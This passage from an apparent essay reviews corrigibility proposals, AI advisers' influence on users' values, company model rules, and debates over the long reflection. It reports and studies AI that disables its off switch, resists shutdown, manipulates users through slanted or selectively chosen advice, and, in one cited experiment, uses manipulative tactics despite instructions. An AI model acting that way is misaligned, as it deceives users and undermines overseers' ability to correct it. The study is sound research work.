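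Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users who began with similar tastes. They designed the simulation so that users became more predictable if they developed certain other tastes. Without the penalty, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed most users towards one of those tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement when judged by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. The gain was almost as large when they trained the recommender on predicted users, which is encouraging because a real company can't look up its users' true preferences. However, the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users' tastes changed, and real people also change their minds because they learn about the world.

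Carroll and colleagues recognised that a system scored only by people's initial preferences would try to keep those preferences the same. Partly for that reason, they added natural preferences, which are the ones people would develop if shown random material. But random material is a poor standard for moral questions. A random selection from the bookshops of 1840s Virginia would have left the planter's son with the views he already had, and the method would have counted a well-chosen book as interference.

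In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove an AI's incentive to change people's views without penalising change itself. A person may approve of advice because it suits her, or because it has changed her views so that the advice now suits her. Their method credits the AI only with the reward an action would earn if her views developed as they would have under some harmless default action. The AI then gains nothing by changing her views, and it isn't trying to keep them the same.

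They illustrate this with an AI that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. Taking the short path is worth 10 points and the long one is worth 1, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes him into the river and gets the 10 points. An AI trained by their method takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as though he were still standing there. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, an adviser trained this way could adapt when Alice's views changed through her own reading, whereas an adviser scored on her initial views would hold her to them for ever.

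The method removes only the AI's motive to influence people's judgement, so it may still influence them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe when side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their simulation of a recommender did not meet that condition, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences reach them from many directions. That would be less true of people who got most of their information from similar AI systems.

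An adviser trained this way also has no incentive to teach. If it mentions the muddled bills, it earns credit only for the 40 people who would have approved anyway. By 2024 Carroll was studying the wider question of, in Hudson's summary, which moment's preferences an AI should serve. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight possible answers and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. Farquhar later worked on training AI to look only one step ahead, with an overseer judging whether each step is promising. For an adviser, this could mean grading the advice before anyone knows whether the user liked it, though the advice would then be only as balanced as the overseer.

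### Formal versions of corrigibility

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) argue that the AI should care only about the power of its principal, the person or group it works for, to understand, guide and correct it. Such an AI would protect itself only because its principal might need it, and would stop doing so when told to shut down. It would ask for advice before taking an irreversible step. Like Christiano, Potham and Harms expect corrigibility to reinforce itself.

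This version covers influence on people as well as shutdown, at least in principle. The AI must not manipulate its principal, and Potham and Harms want to test whether it does so gradually over long use. But it also must not try to improve its principal on its own initiative. In one of their training examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust was invented, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history to educate him. They label this a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than his power to correct it. They would deal with bad principals by other means, such as certifying the people who control these systems and setting technical limits on certain harmful actions. The proposal is a plan for experiments on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and has no results yet.

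Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five objectives in order of priority: wait for human permission, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and be useful. Each has its own score, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. In a simple case, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions. The truthfulness score is +1 if every statement is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie takes 2 × 4 = 8 points off the weighted total. Lying could gain the AI at most 3 points for caution and 2 for usefulness, so it always lowers the total.

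Nayebi proves that an AI following these priorities is corrigible in a single decision. He extends the result to many decisions and to AI systems that create others, and limits the probability of failure when the AI has learned the scores imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an AI modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although checking over a limited period is feasible.

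The proofs mainly concern shutdown and correction. The truthfulness score rules out lies, but the AI can still select which facts to present. If both kinds of advice about ageing parents contain only true sentences, they score equally on truthfulness, and usefulness may decide between them. When usefulness is measured by approval, the slanted advice wins by 90 to 60. A designer could count changes in the user's opinions as effects to avoid, but the AI would then avoid teaching the user anything. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible AI can be harmful overall. His proof that this one is beneficial assumes a vigilant person who switches it off whenever that is the better choice given everything she has seen and heard. Someone who doesn't notice that the AI has selected the facts may not be vigilant enough to meet this assumption.

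Hudson's approach turns any ordinary goal into a corrigible version of it. Suppose an AI earns a reward of 10 for finishing a job and nothing if someone stops it, and it can disconnect its off switch by giving up 1 of its reward. If it expects someone to stop it, disconnecting the switch is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth nothing. Hudson first gives the AI a way to refuse correction without losing any reward. Disconnecting the switch now only lowers its reward, because it can do the job and refuse to stop, which is worth 10. Hudson then rewards each action with the amount it would have earned if the AI had refused correction, whether or not it does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, doing the job and accepting correction is worth 10.1, while disconnecting the switch is worth at most 9.1, so the AI leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. It considers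 only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect future rewards.

This also removes one motive for manipulating people. The AI gains nothing by talking its developers out of a correction, because its reward is already calculated as if no correction will take effect. But the method doesn't discourage ways of avoiding correction that don't lower the reward, and a reassuring sentence may lower it very little, if at all. Other motives for influencing people also remain. When nobody asks for a change, the new goal favours the same actions as the old one, so an adviser trained on approval would still slant its advice. It would accept retraining, but 90 of its 100 users are satisfied and would not ask for any. Hudson says that any commitment to keeping people well informed would have to come from the original goal.

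Of the three proposals, Hudson's has the most experimental support. Two experiments tested shutdown and large changes of goal in gridworlds, simple computer games on a grid of squares. The later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, added tests on language models that were writing code and had been given the constructed goal in their prompts. The models accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when nobody intervened. These small-scale tests of correction don't show whether an AI would leave its users' values alone.

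### Asking without influencing

Even an AI that doesn't want to influence people has to ask them what they want, and Dai objected that it may not know how to do so without corrupting them. Suppose an AI has found a treatment that would let people switch off grief, and it needs to know whether Alice thinks anyone should use it. It can describe a widow who sleeps through the night again, or a man who looks at a photograph of his dead son and feels nothing. Alice has never thought about the question, so her answer may depend largely on which description she hears. An AI that is too cautious to ask may do nothing or choose a poor option because it seems safe, but one that isn't cautious enough may corrupt her despite trying hard not to.

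Dai thought the AI would have to break a large question into smaller ones that a person could safely handle, and then infer what she would say about the whole. That takes considerable skill, and an AI that lacked it could harm her and learn the wrong answer. Shah preferred to give AI new kinds of work gradually, so that people had time to decide what they wanted. People would start out very averse to risk and would deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact. Dai replied that some people would be less careful, and their AI systems might out-compete those of cautious people. Shah hoped to solve that by getting people to agree on caution, which Dai thought was really hard.

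Dai also suggested building AI that was as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones. Alice could then ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt her, or whether an argument was good or merely persuasive. Shah doubted that this needed special technical work. If Alice would, on reflection, want such help, an AI trying to help her should already provide it. If she wouldn't, he didn't see why she would use an AI that imposed it on her.

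Christiano replied to Dai that corrigibility always means corrigibility by somebody, and that this somebody need not be people as they are now. An AI could defer to people in some safe environment, or to an idealised version of them, using the kind of predicted deliberation he had described in 2012. It could settle the question about grief by working out what Alice would say after years of calm thought, without showing her either description today.

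Suppose Alice tries to switch off her AI, but it predicts that a wiser Alice would want it to keep running. Dai pointed out that if the AI serves the wiser Alice, it will resist the real one. Christiano agreed that people might want to make AI accept shutdown in every case, even when their wiser selves would not have asked for it, because the prediction could be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let predictions guide what the AI recommends and give the real Alice control of the switch, but an influence that corrupts her can still affect how she uses it.

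Agreements between people raise a related difficulty. If Alice and Bob use an AI to enforce a promise to share resources, neither can be allowed to redirect it alone. A comment under *Corrigibility* suggested that such an AI could answer to a court, but this leaves open how to set up a court that both trust.

### Advisers who push back

A deferential AI also defers to people who don't want to deliberate. If it only carries out instructions, it won't interrupt a user who is about to make a hasty, permanent decision. Shah was optimistic about AI helping with metaphilosophy if the people in charge of the AI cared about the subject, and very pessimistic if they did not.

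MacAskill therefore wants AI advisers with some moral character. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he compares a president whose advisers have good character with one surrounded by "cronies and yes-men". A good adviser would push back where appropriate, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". It would tell people what their parents needed even if approval fell from 90 to 60.

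MacAskill would prefer that developers build AI that is uncertain about ethics and tries to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, rather than install a finished moral theory. He argues that an AI that reasons about ethics in a somewhat mistaken way may discover its mistakes, while an AI with a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to preserve that view. This is similar to Christiano's ravine argument, except that the AI's moral reasoning corrects the errors instead of the user. That gives less protection if the reasoning is bad, because the AI may not listen to the person who notices. MacAskill accepts that there may be major trade-offs with corrigibility, and he wants developers to pursue both. He also doubts that companies will build morally uncertain AI, since they prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

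Gentle guidance from an AI used by millions of people could steer a whole society. If AI had existed in 1840s Virginia, its developers would probably have learned their ethics from other respectable Virginians, and it might have gently guided the planter's son back to his father's opinions. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* discusses a version of this worry, that a company could give its AI values that ignored other legitimate views, or use it to turn the public against regulation. One proposed remedy is for AI to act on its own initiative only for uncontroversial purposes, which would rule out trying to widen or narrow access to abortion. What users would collectively want could determine which purposes qualify. This would prevent much partisan steering, but if the users had been Virginia's planters, it would also have prevented an AI adviser from questioning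 slavery.

Even a purely deferential AI influences people, because their instructions leave a lot open. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI how to vote. She has only weak opinions about the parties and about how to think the question through, so many kinds of reply would satisfy her. The AI could list the parties' policies, ask what she cares about most, or recommend a candidate. Each reply obeys her, but they could lead to different votes. Someone has to choose what the AI does by default, and at present that is mostly the company that trains it.

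The two sides come closest to agreeing on advice about how to decide. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes high-stakes cases in which an AI should say how important the decision is and ask whether the person ought to consult more people, gather more information or consider other options. Current AI often gives a detailed analysis without first getting enough context. If the person has missed an important ethical consideration, the AI should sometimes mention it openly, without applying pressure. The person can then reject it, which is harder to do with a slant they haven't noticed. The AI still chooses which considerations to raise, so this limits its influence without removing it. Companies may also lose few customers by doing this. MacAskill and Davidson expect that encouragement to reflect might mildly annoy people, but not enough to make them switch to another company's AI.

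### What companies ask of their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than any individual could. Claude may change someone's mind with evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If it would be uncomfortable telling a person how it was influencing them, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection.

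Anthropic's constitution for Claude falls between Harms and MacAskill on the larger dispute. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and lets it object openly or refuse to take part, but wants it to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids its assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and omitting relevant facts as steering, and it also tells the assistant not to flatter people. These rules cover the slanted advice about ageing parents, which Nayebi's truthfulness score would not penalise.

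Written rules are in use, but they protect people only as far as models follow them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics even though the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. This gives some reason to doubt that models will reliably follow written rules, although the experiment used artificial instructions and Gemini comes from a different company than the models these rules govern.

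In a 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that an independent agency could rate models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Its tests would check whether a model gives good reasons, can detect when it is making things up, and avoids statements that are true but misleading. These tests would work best on questions with known answers. To find out whether a model encouraged independent thinking, the agency would also have to test how well its users reasoned after losing access to it.

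## Plans for a long reflection

The long reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose is meant to postpone irreversible choices. An AI adviser that leaves people free to make up their own minds is little help if someone else has already made those choices. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected much of what the two had said about the idea and later added passages from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

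### Three stages

Ord's plan begins with existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential is low and stays low. People then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best. After that they take the irreversible steps that would bring it about, such as settling other galaxies.

Security comes first because the reflection would take so long. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about one in a thousand per century.

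The figure of 10,000 years comes from MacAskill, who in 2018 imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending that long debating what is valuable. He compared them to someone who should think for at least a few minutes before committing to a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its life as seven hours is of an 80-year life. In another interview that year, MacAskill suggested a million years, which would be about a month on the same scale. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists other estimates, from Ord's "centuries (or more)", which he called a guess, to Dai's thousands or millions of years.

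Most of the 10 billion people would not have to be philosophers. MichaelA suspected that MacAskill was also counting people who helped indirectly by keeping the economy going. Ord expected life and progress in most areas to continue, and compared the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields went on for centuries. People could also do bold things before the reflection was finished, provided they had enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step. They might approve a genetic change that prevented a painful disease long before they agreed on what to do with other galaxies.

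MacAskill wanted AI to do moral philosophy during the long reflection by offering arguments and perhaps creating new experiences that would inform people's judgement. People would decide what was right, although they might very gradually hand over some of those decisions. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what was right and then do it. He hoped that people with different values would converge on a shared goal. If they didn't, they could compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss.

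Ord wanted the long reflection to reach conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later, not just a compromise between today's factions. He admitted that current political debate falls far short of this.

### Why Ord wants no formal structure

Ord gave more detail in 2026, in an exchange with Dai under Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said the reflection would ideally last thousands of years and take place before anyone built superintelligence. In his view, building it is dangerous and nobody has to take that risk. People could instead use narrower, safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software.

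Ord thought that MacAskill had also imagined the reflection happening before superintelligence. But MacAskill's 2018 descriptions included far more intelligence than exists now and an economy already run by AI. People would need much more protection if superintelligence came first, because they would have to deliberate within reach of a superintelligent persuader, and the reflection would depend on message screening and corrigible AI from the start.

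Ord also doesn't want a formal structure for the thinking. Moral progress over the past three thousand years came from philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, with nobody in charge and often with very few people free to take part. He expects the same messy process to succeed if people remove the traps it could get stuck in and give it enough time. He accepts that people could improve on it, but fears that a formal design would bring its own traps.

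Suppose a world academy of ethics decides which arguments deserve a public hearing, and its members choose their own successors. If respectable Virginians had founded it in 1840, they would have chosen people who shared their views on slavery, and those people would have done the same. Without an academy, an abolitionist rejected by one publisher could go to another.

Three thousand years of progress is encouraging evidence, but it comes from a single history in which lock-in was hardly possible, and some of the progress may have been luck. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might therefore undo that progress. If today's values are unusually good by chance, another thousand years of random change could make them more ordinary. MacAskill agreed that the world could easily have missed gains such as the abolition of slavery and the rise of democracy,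 but denied that moral change is generally random.

Ord wants formal rules that give some control over dangerous actions and almost none over how people think. In *The Precipice*, he compares the first two stages of his plan to designing a constitution for humanity. He rejects a single world state because it might become totalitarian or lock in bad values, and prefers the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

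### Institutions for future generations

MacAskill has helped design institutions in much more detail, though for a different purpose. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), John and MacAskill look for ways to make governments take more account of people who will live centuries from now. Elected politicians usually look two to five years ahead, partly because voters reward benefits they can see before the next election.

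John and MacAskill think governments could adopt three of their reforms immediately. One is a research institute inside government that sets its own agenda, tracks long-term trends and reports on the likely effects of policies. The United States had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Congress closed it even though its work on synthetic fuels had helped save about $60 billion.

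Another reform is a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years. Many governments already require environmental impact statements, and a bill introduced in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead. Legislators who proposed a harmful bill might only be embarrassed, or might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill want harms centuries away to count as much as near ones, provided there is some reason to expect them. They also propose a permanent citizens' assembly, whose randomly chosen members would advise the government on behalf of future generations.

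Their most ambitious proposal is a second legislative chamber devoted entirely to future generations. A bill would have to pass both chambers, so neither present nor future people's interests could dominate. The members would be ordinary citizens chosen at random, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts. The chamber would agree on measurable long-term targets with an independent research body, and members would have to justify their decisions by those targets.

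Members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out. If a member votes in 2040 to limit how much water farmers may pump from an aquifer, officials in 2070 could check whether the chamber met its targets and set her pension accordingly. Alternatively, the members sitting in 2070 could set it, knowing that their own successors will judge them the same way. John and MacAskill hope that this chain of judgements would make each generation of members think far ahead.

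The chain could work well while values improved. If Virginia had had such a chamber in 1840, a member who voted against slavery might have been unpopular at the time but later received a good pension. But the pension would also give members a reason to influence what their successors admire, for example by changing what schools teach, just as an AI trained on approval can do better by changing the people who judge it. Fixed targets would reduce this temptation, but they would also commit the chamber to an earlier generation's idea of what was worth measuring.

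John and MacAskill also list five ideas that need more research:

- longer terms between elections
- new ways for governments to commit themselves to long-term policies
- extra votes for parents to cast on behalf of their children
- taxes and rewards for long-run effects
- public pensions tied to how well the country does

They designed these measures to counter political short-termism, and their chapter doesn't mention the long reflection. Most of the measures would help a government that already knew what counted as harm. For example, an official writing a posterity impact statement could estimate how many copies of human minds a new law would lead people to create, but to complete the statement she would have to decide whether creating and deleting them was wrong. People would spend the long reflection trying to answer questions of that kind. Stronger means of commitment could even hinder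 the reflection, because they let one generation restrict the choices of the next.

Such bodies may also be short-lived. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that institutions with strong powers are currently too partisan to outlast a change of government, and they describe the second chamber as speculative. Research institutes and impact assessments similar to the proposed ones are already in use, but the chamber has been designed and never tried.

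### Rules for the period itself

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* contains some rules that apply to the long reflection, which Larks (2022) quotes and criticises in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. MacAskill wanted a diversity of cultures with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to move is some evidence about which societies are better. There might be international limits on each country's population to stop one culture from conquering the rest. Society would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians, and humanity would wait many centuries before spreading to the stars.

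Larks found that the rules about migration conflict with the rules about population. Once the most attractive country reaches its population limit, nobody else can move there, so migration no longer shows how attractive it is. People might also rush into a country that they expect to reach its limit soon. Migration can be misleading even without limits. Suppose one society raises many children, and another raises none but is slightly more pleasant for adults. People will move from the first to the second, so the second will look better even though it could not survive without the first.

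The rule against lying would also miss many ways that reasoning can be corrupted without a deliberate lie. Researchers can mislead themselves by repeating an analysis until it gives the answer they wanted, and people can avoid a thought because their friends would disapprove of it.

Even so, these rules are more specific than most of what others have written about the long reflection. *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) has a section on institutional design, but it mostly points to possible models such as the United Nations and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its compiler, Will Aldred, found no work on how a country that built superintelligence first could convincingly promise to share power with the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the long reflection as an open research question, and the idea as a whole remains a stated principle. Ord's preference for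 an informal process partly explains this, but it doesn't explain the lack of detail about who would enforce the limits on irreversible steps.

### Getting there and staying there

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), argues that humanity could not reach the long reflection without first making the choices that the reflection is supposed to postpone. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single dominant power. Either would be a momentous and possibly irreversible political choice. MacAskill also suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence before or during the reflection, although whether to change human nature is one of the main questions they would have to discuss.

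This objection depends on how much control security requires. A treaty under which countries inspect one another's weapons is a serious political choice, but a later generation can amend or leave it, whereas a world state with a monopoly on force may be permanent. Ord's minimal rules are meant to resemble the treaty. If they are too weak, Stocker is right, and people will have to settle at least one large question before they have thought about it properly. In *The Precipice*, Ord allowed that some ethical questions might be too urgent to wait for security, and said that people should explore those while they work toward it.

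Stocker's other practical objection is that someone would break the agreement. Suppose a country values settling the galaxy on its own terms at 100, and its share of whatever a completed reflection would lead to at 150. It gets nothing if it waits and another country settles first. If it is sure the others will wait, it waits too, because 150 is more than 100. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will wait, waiting is worth 75 and it should start settling now. Other countries can see this, which makes them less willing to wait.

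Stocker concludes that the reflection would have no chance of being completed if everyone knew that breaking it was in their interest. That is too strong in this example, because a country that thinks the chance of completion is above two-thirds does better by waiting. The agreement can therefore last while trust is high, but it might collapse quickly after a scare. Enforcement would make it more stable, since a country that expected to be caught would gain less by breaking it. Stocker thinks enforcement would require authoritarian institutions, and whether to create them is another choice that the reflection was supposed to examine first.

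MichaelA acknowledged that nobody had a detailed answer to this problem. He argued that humanity will have to find some way to restrain reckless countries and groups just to survive, so a civilisation that reaches a long reflection will probably have some idea of how to do it. This is plausible for weapons, which frighten everyone, but less so for temptations that seem harmless. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, one commenter doubted that any government could fund research on the diseases of old age while forbidding treatments that let people live past 120. Yet a population that no longer aged would be very different, and it would be hard to persuade people to accept ageing and dying again.

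Stocker also asked why about 500 generations should give up new technologies for the sake of people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Longer lives might solve this, because the same people would live to see the end of the reflection, but extending lives is one of the changes people were supposed to reflect on first. People would give up less under Ord's version, which allows most kinds of progress, but they would still have to do without some things they may badly want.

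### Change that nobody chooses

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much more control than preventing a nuclear war, and in his view only a world government could exercise that control.

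He also feared that the period might never end, because people would grow up in a static world of discussion about values and come to think of it as the proper way to live. If ending it required 90% of the population to agree, and 11% had grown fond of it, they could keep everyone else in it for ever.

Ord replied in 2026 that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended. People would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. Each step would be delayed until people were confident that the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had established that the risk was unavoidable. They would then take the steps that seemed worth it. This answers the worry about a static world. It also makes a permanent veto less likely, because there would be no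 single vote on whether to end the reflection.

Ord's rule about radical steps doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about small changes. Suppose that people spend slightly more time with AI companions each year and slightly less with one another. After 60 years, few remember how to make friends with someone who sometimes disagrees with them. Nobody took a radical step, so Ord's rule would not have applied. But the society that is supposed to do the reflecting has become worse at it. To prevent this, someone would have to supervise ordinary life, which is what Hanson objects to. Ord can reasonably accept some drift to preserve freedom, but he then has to rely on people noticing it and changing course.

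The forum discussion ran into the same difficulty. One commenter suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those impossible to reverse even in principle, as long as society continued to seek the truth. Another answered that almost everything short of extinction is reversible if someone is willing to commit enough resources. A workable rule would therefore have to limit the resources a reversal could require, and nobody in the discussion suggested a limit.

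### Thinking when nothing is urgent

People might also think less well during a long reflection. Larks shared Dai's worry about losing the discipline of competition, and added that a lack of economic growth could distort moral argument. Growth lets most people become better off without taking anything from anyone else. Without it, one person's gain is another's loss, so people would put more effort into arguing about who deserves what, using moral arguments whose conclusions they had chosen in advance. Larks admitted that MacAskill had not clearly ruled out growth, and Ord's version would allow it, at least until the economy ran short of what Earth could supply.

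Stocker doubted that philosophy improves when philosophers have nothing to worry about. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, but he could not have written it without living through the war. In a comment on Larks's post, the researcher Lukas Gloor suggested that moral commitment may be similar, because many people become dedicated to a cause out of desperation about something happening now. If humanity has already dealt with poverty, disease and the treatment of farm animals, people who form their values during the reflection may never feel that desperation. Gloor thought their values would probably be different as a result, though he did not say they would be worse.

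The planter's son changed his mind partly because he met people who had escaped slavery. People in a safe and prosperous world could read about suffering, but they would have fewer chances to meet anyone who had recently endured it. On the other hand, his father had a large financial interest in not changing his own mind, and people in such a world would have fewer interests of that kind.

Stocker was also unsure that there would be an answer to find. He drew on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine values conflict and that no society can fully realise all of them. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation, while Sparta offered discipline and shared military service, and no city could have the full virtues of both. MacAskill's suggestion of compromise was a partial reply. He also considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe,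 perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but if some moral view is correct, many owners might miss it.

### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai's 2026 essay proposes renaming the long reflection the "Long Self-Correction" because he thinks "reflection" wrongly suggests that people mainly lack time to think. In his view, people are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, and AI that faithfully adopted their values would inherit their flaws. He thinks correcting these flaws will take a long time and may not succeed.

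He lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral theory, they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. Morality often works as a contest for status, in which careful thought may go unrewarded. People also want power and rank, which they can have only if others have less, but they rarely discuss this when they plan the future. They are easy to manipulate and can mislead themselves through hero worship or a plausible philosophical system. They don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it. Because they don't see how these flaws reinforce one another, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI corrigible.

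More time for reflection might not correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose a society judges some moral question once a decade, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each judgement has a random error, typically of 30 points. A flaw that everyone shares also shifts every judgement by 20 points in the same direction. If the society averages the 100 judgements it makes over a thousand years, the typical random error falls to 3 points, but the shared error is still 20. Thinking for longer removes the shared error only if people discover the flaw.

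One of Dai's examples of people overrating themselves is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he was making money to do as much good as possible. One reader answered that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence. Another asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Dai's essay gives no test for this, so a society that overrated itself could declare the correction finished too early.

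His main reason for hope, which is close to Ord's, is that people seem to have made progress on these flaws over a very long period, though he finds it mysterious how they did. He wants to preserve the conditions in which that progress happened and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently. Like the long reflection, this is a stated principle.

Ord agreed with much of the essay and saw the two ideas as parts of the same process. He said he had not explicitly thought about several of the flaws when he wrote *The Precipice*. He would add scientific knowledge to what people need, because they have to know what is achievable before they can choose well. But Dai had not fully convinced him, and he wasn't sure how to make clear sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. The only philosophers available for comparison are human. Dai could point to calibration, since someone who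 is often certain but wrong is overconfident no matter how well anyone else could have done, but this works only for questions that people have since settled.

### Whether security can come first

Ord and Dai disagree about the order of the stages. Ord wants security before the long reflection. He compares this to putting out the current fires and building good defences against new ones before settling down to think. Dai thinks that humanity will be secure only once the correction is largely complete. Even if people had removed every other danger, they might still talk themselves into bad values that they could never abandon, or overconfidently decide that they had thought enough and act on a mistaken answer. Either could permanently destroy humanity's potential, which is what existential security is supposed to prevent.

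Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If failed deliberation counts as an existential risk, nobody can eliminate that risk before deliberating. Ord accepted that his two steps, first removing existential risks and then reflecting, were a simplification. He could still argue for dealing with engineered pandemics and nuclear war first, and Dai gave no reason to leave those until later.

The rest of the disagreement is about how traps work. Ord expects them to close slowly enough for people to learn about them and get out in time. An intolerant movement that begins with 1% of the population and doubles its share every 20 years would have 64% after 120 years. Historians would have time to notice, and opponents would have several generations to argue against it. But the people who join would not see it as a trap, and after a century there would be fewer outsiders left to warn them. Ord's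 optimism is justified if members lose interest or their children rebel, but Dai's worry is more realistic if the movement also teaches its members to distrust outsiders.

Ord puts the reflection before superintelligence. This makes slow traps more likely, because people would face human persuaders and fairly limited machines. It also requires persuading every country and company that could build superintelligence to wait for centuries. As of December 5, 2026, several of them are still trying to build it.

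### Viatopia

MacAskill now assumes that superintelligence may come soon. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes a society that may not know what its ideal future looks like but is on course for a very good one. The word means "by way of this place". He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can tell that a good education will keep her options open. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, and there may be others.

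MacAskill contrasts this with two other ways of planning. Utopians decide on a perfect society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. Others fix the most urgent problems first. He thinks fixing problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence brings many large ones at once and governments have to choose, for example, between curing diseases as fast as possible and slowing down to become wiser.

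*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, as an intelligent and well-informed observer would judge from today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of reaching 5 has an expected value of 56, so it is a viatopia. A society with a 45% chance of reaching 100 and a 55% chance of reaching nothing has an expected value of 45, which is below the threshold. Applying the definition requires putting a value on whole futures, and people don't yet agree on how to do that.

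MacAskill's list of conditions, which he calls provisional, is therefore more useful in practice. A society would want some of them whatever its aims: wealth, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Others would help it choose well. It should keep many futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Its debates should let better arguments win over time, and its decision-making should help people achieve what they care about. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

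MacAskill suggests that viatopia doesn't have to last long, because people with superintelligent help might do a great deal of reflecting in a short time. This would ease Stocker's worry about defection, since a country is more likely to wait five years than five thousand. Stocker considered a similar idea in 2020, a computer that works out the answers in a few days, but objected that people would still have to make dangerous choices while building it. And even if an AI could read every argument about grief in an afternoon, a person could need years to find out whether she agreed with its conclusion.

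Dai mainly criticized the condition that better arguments should win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect on their values well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. As with message screening, he thought the solution was progress in metaphilosophy, but here that progress would have to convince everyone. Until then, a government trying to make better arguments win would have to rely on its own opinion of which arguments are better.

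David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The analogy with a teenager partly answers this, because people with very different ambitions benefit from learning to read. The analogy works well for wealth and safety, but less well for stability, which is desirable only if the arrangements being preserved are good. Mathers also pointed out that the essay does not cover concentrated power. A dictator could preside over wealth, peace and very low risk while personally deciding which arguments the public heard.

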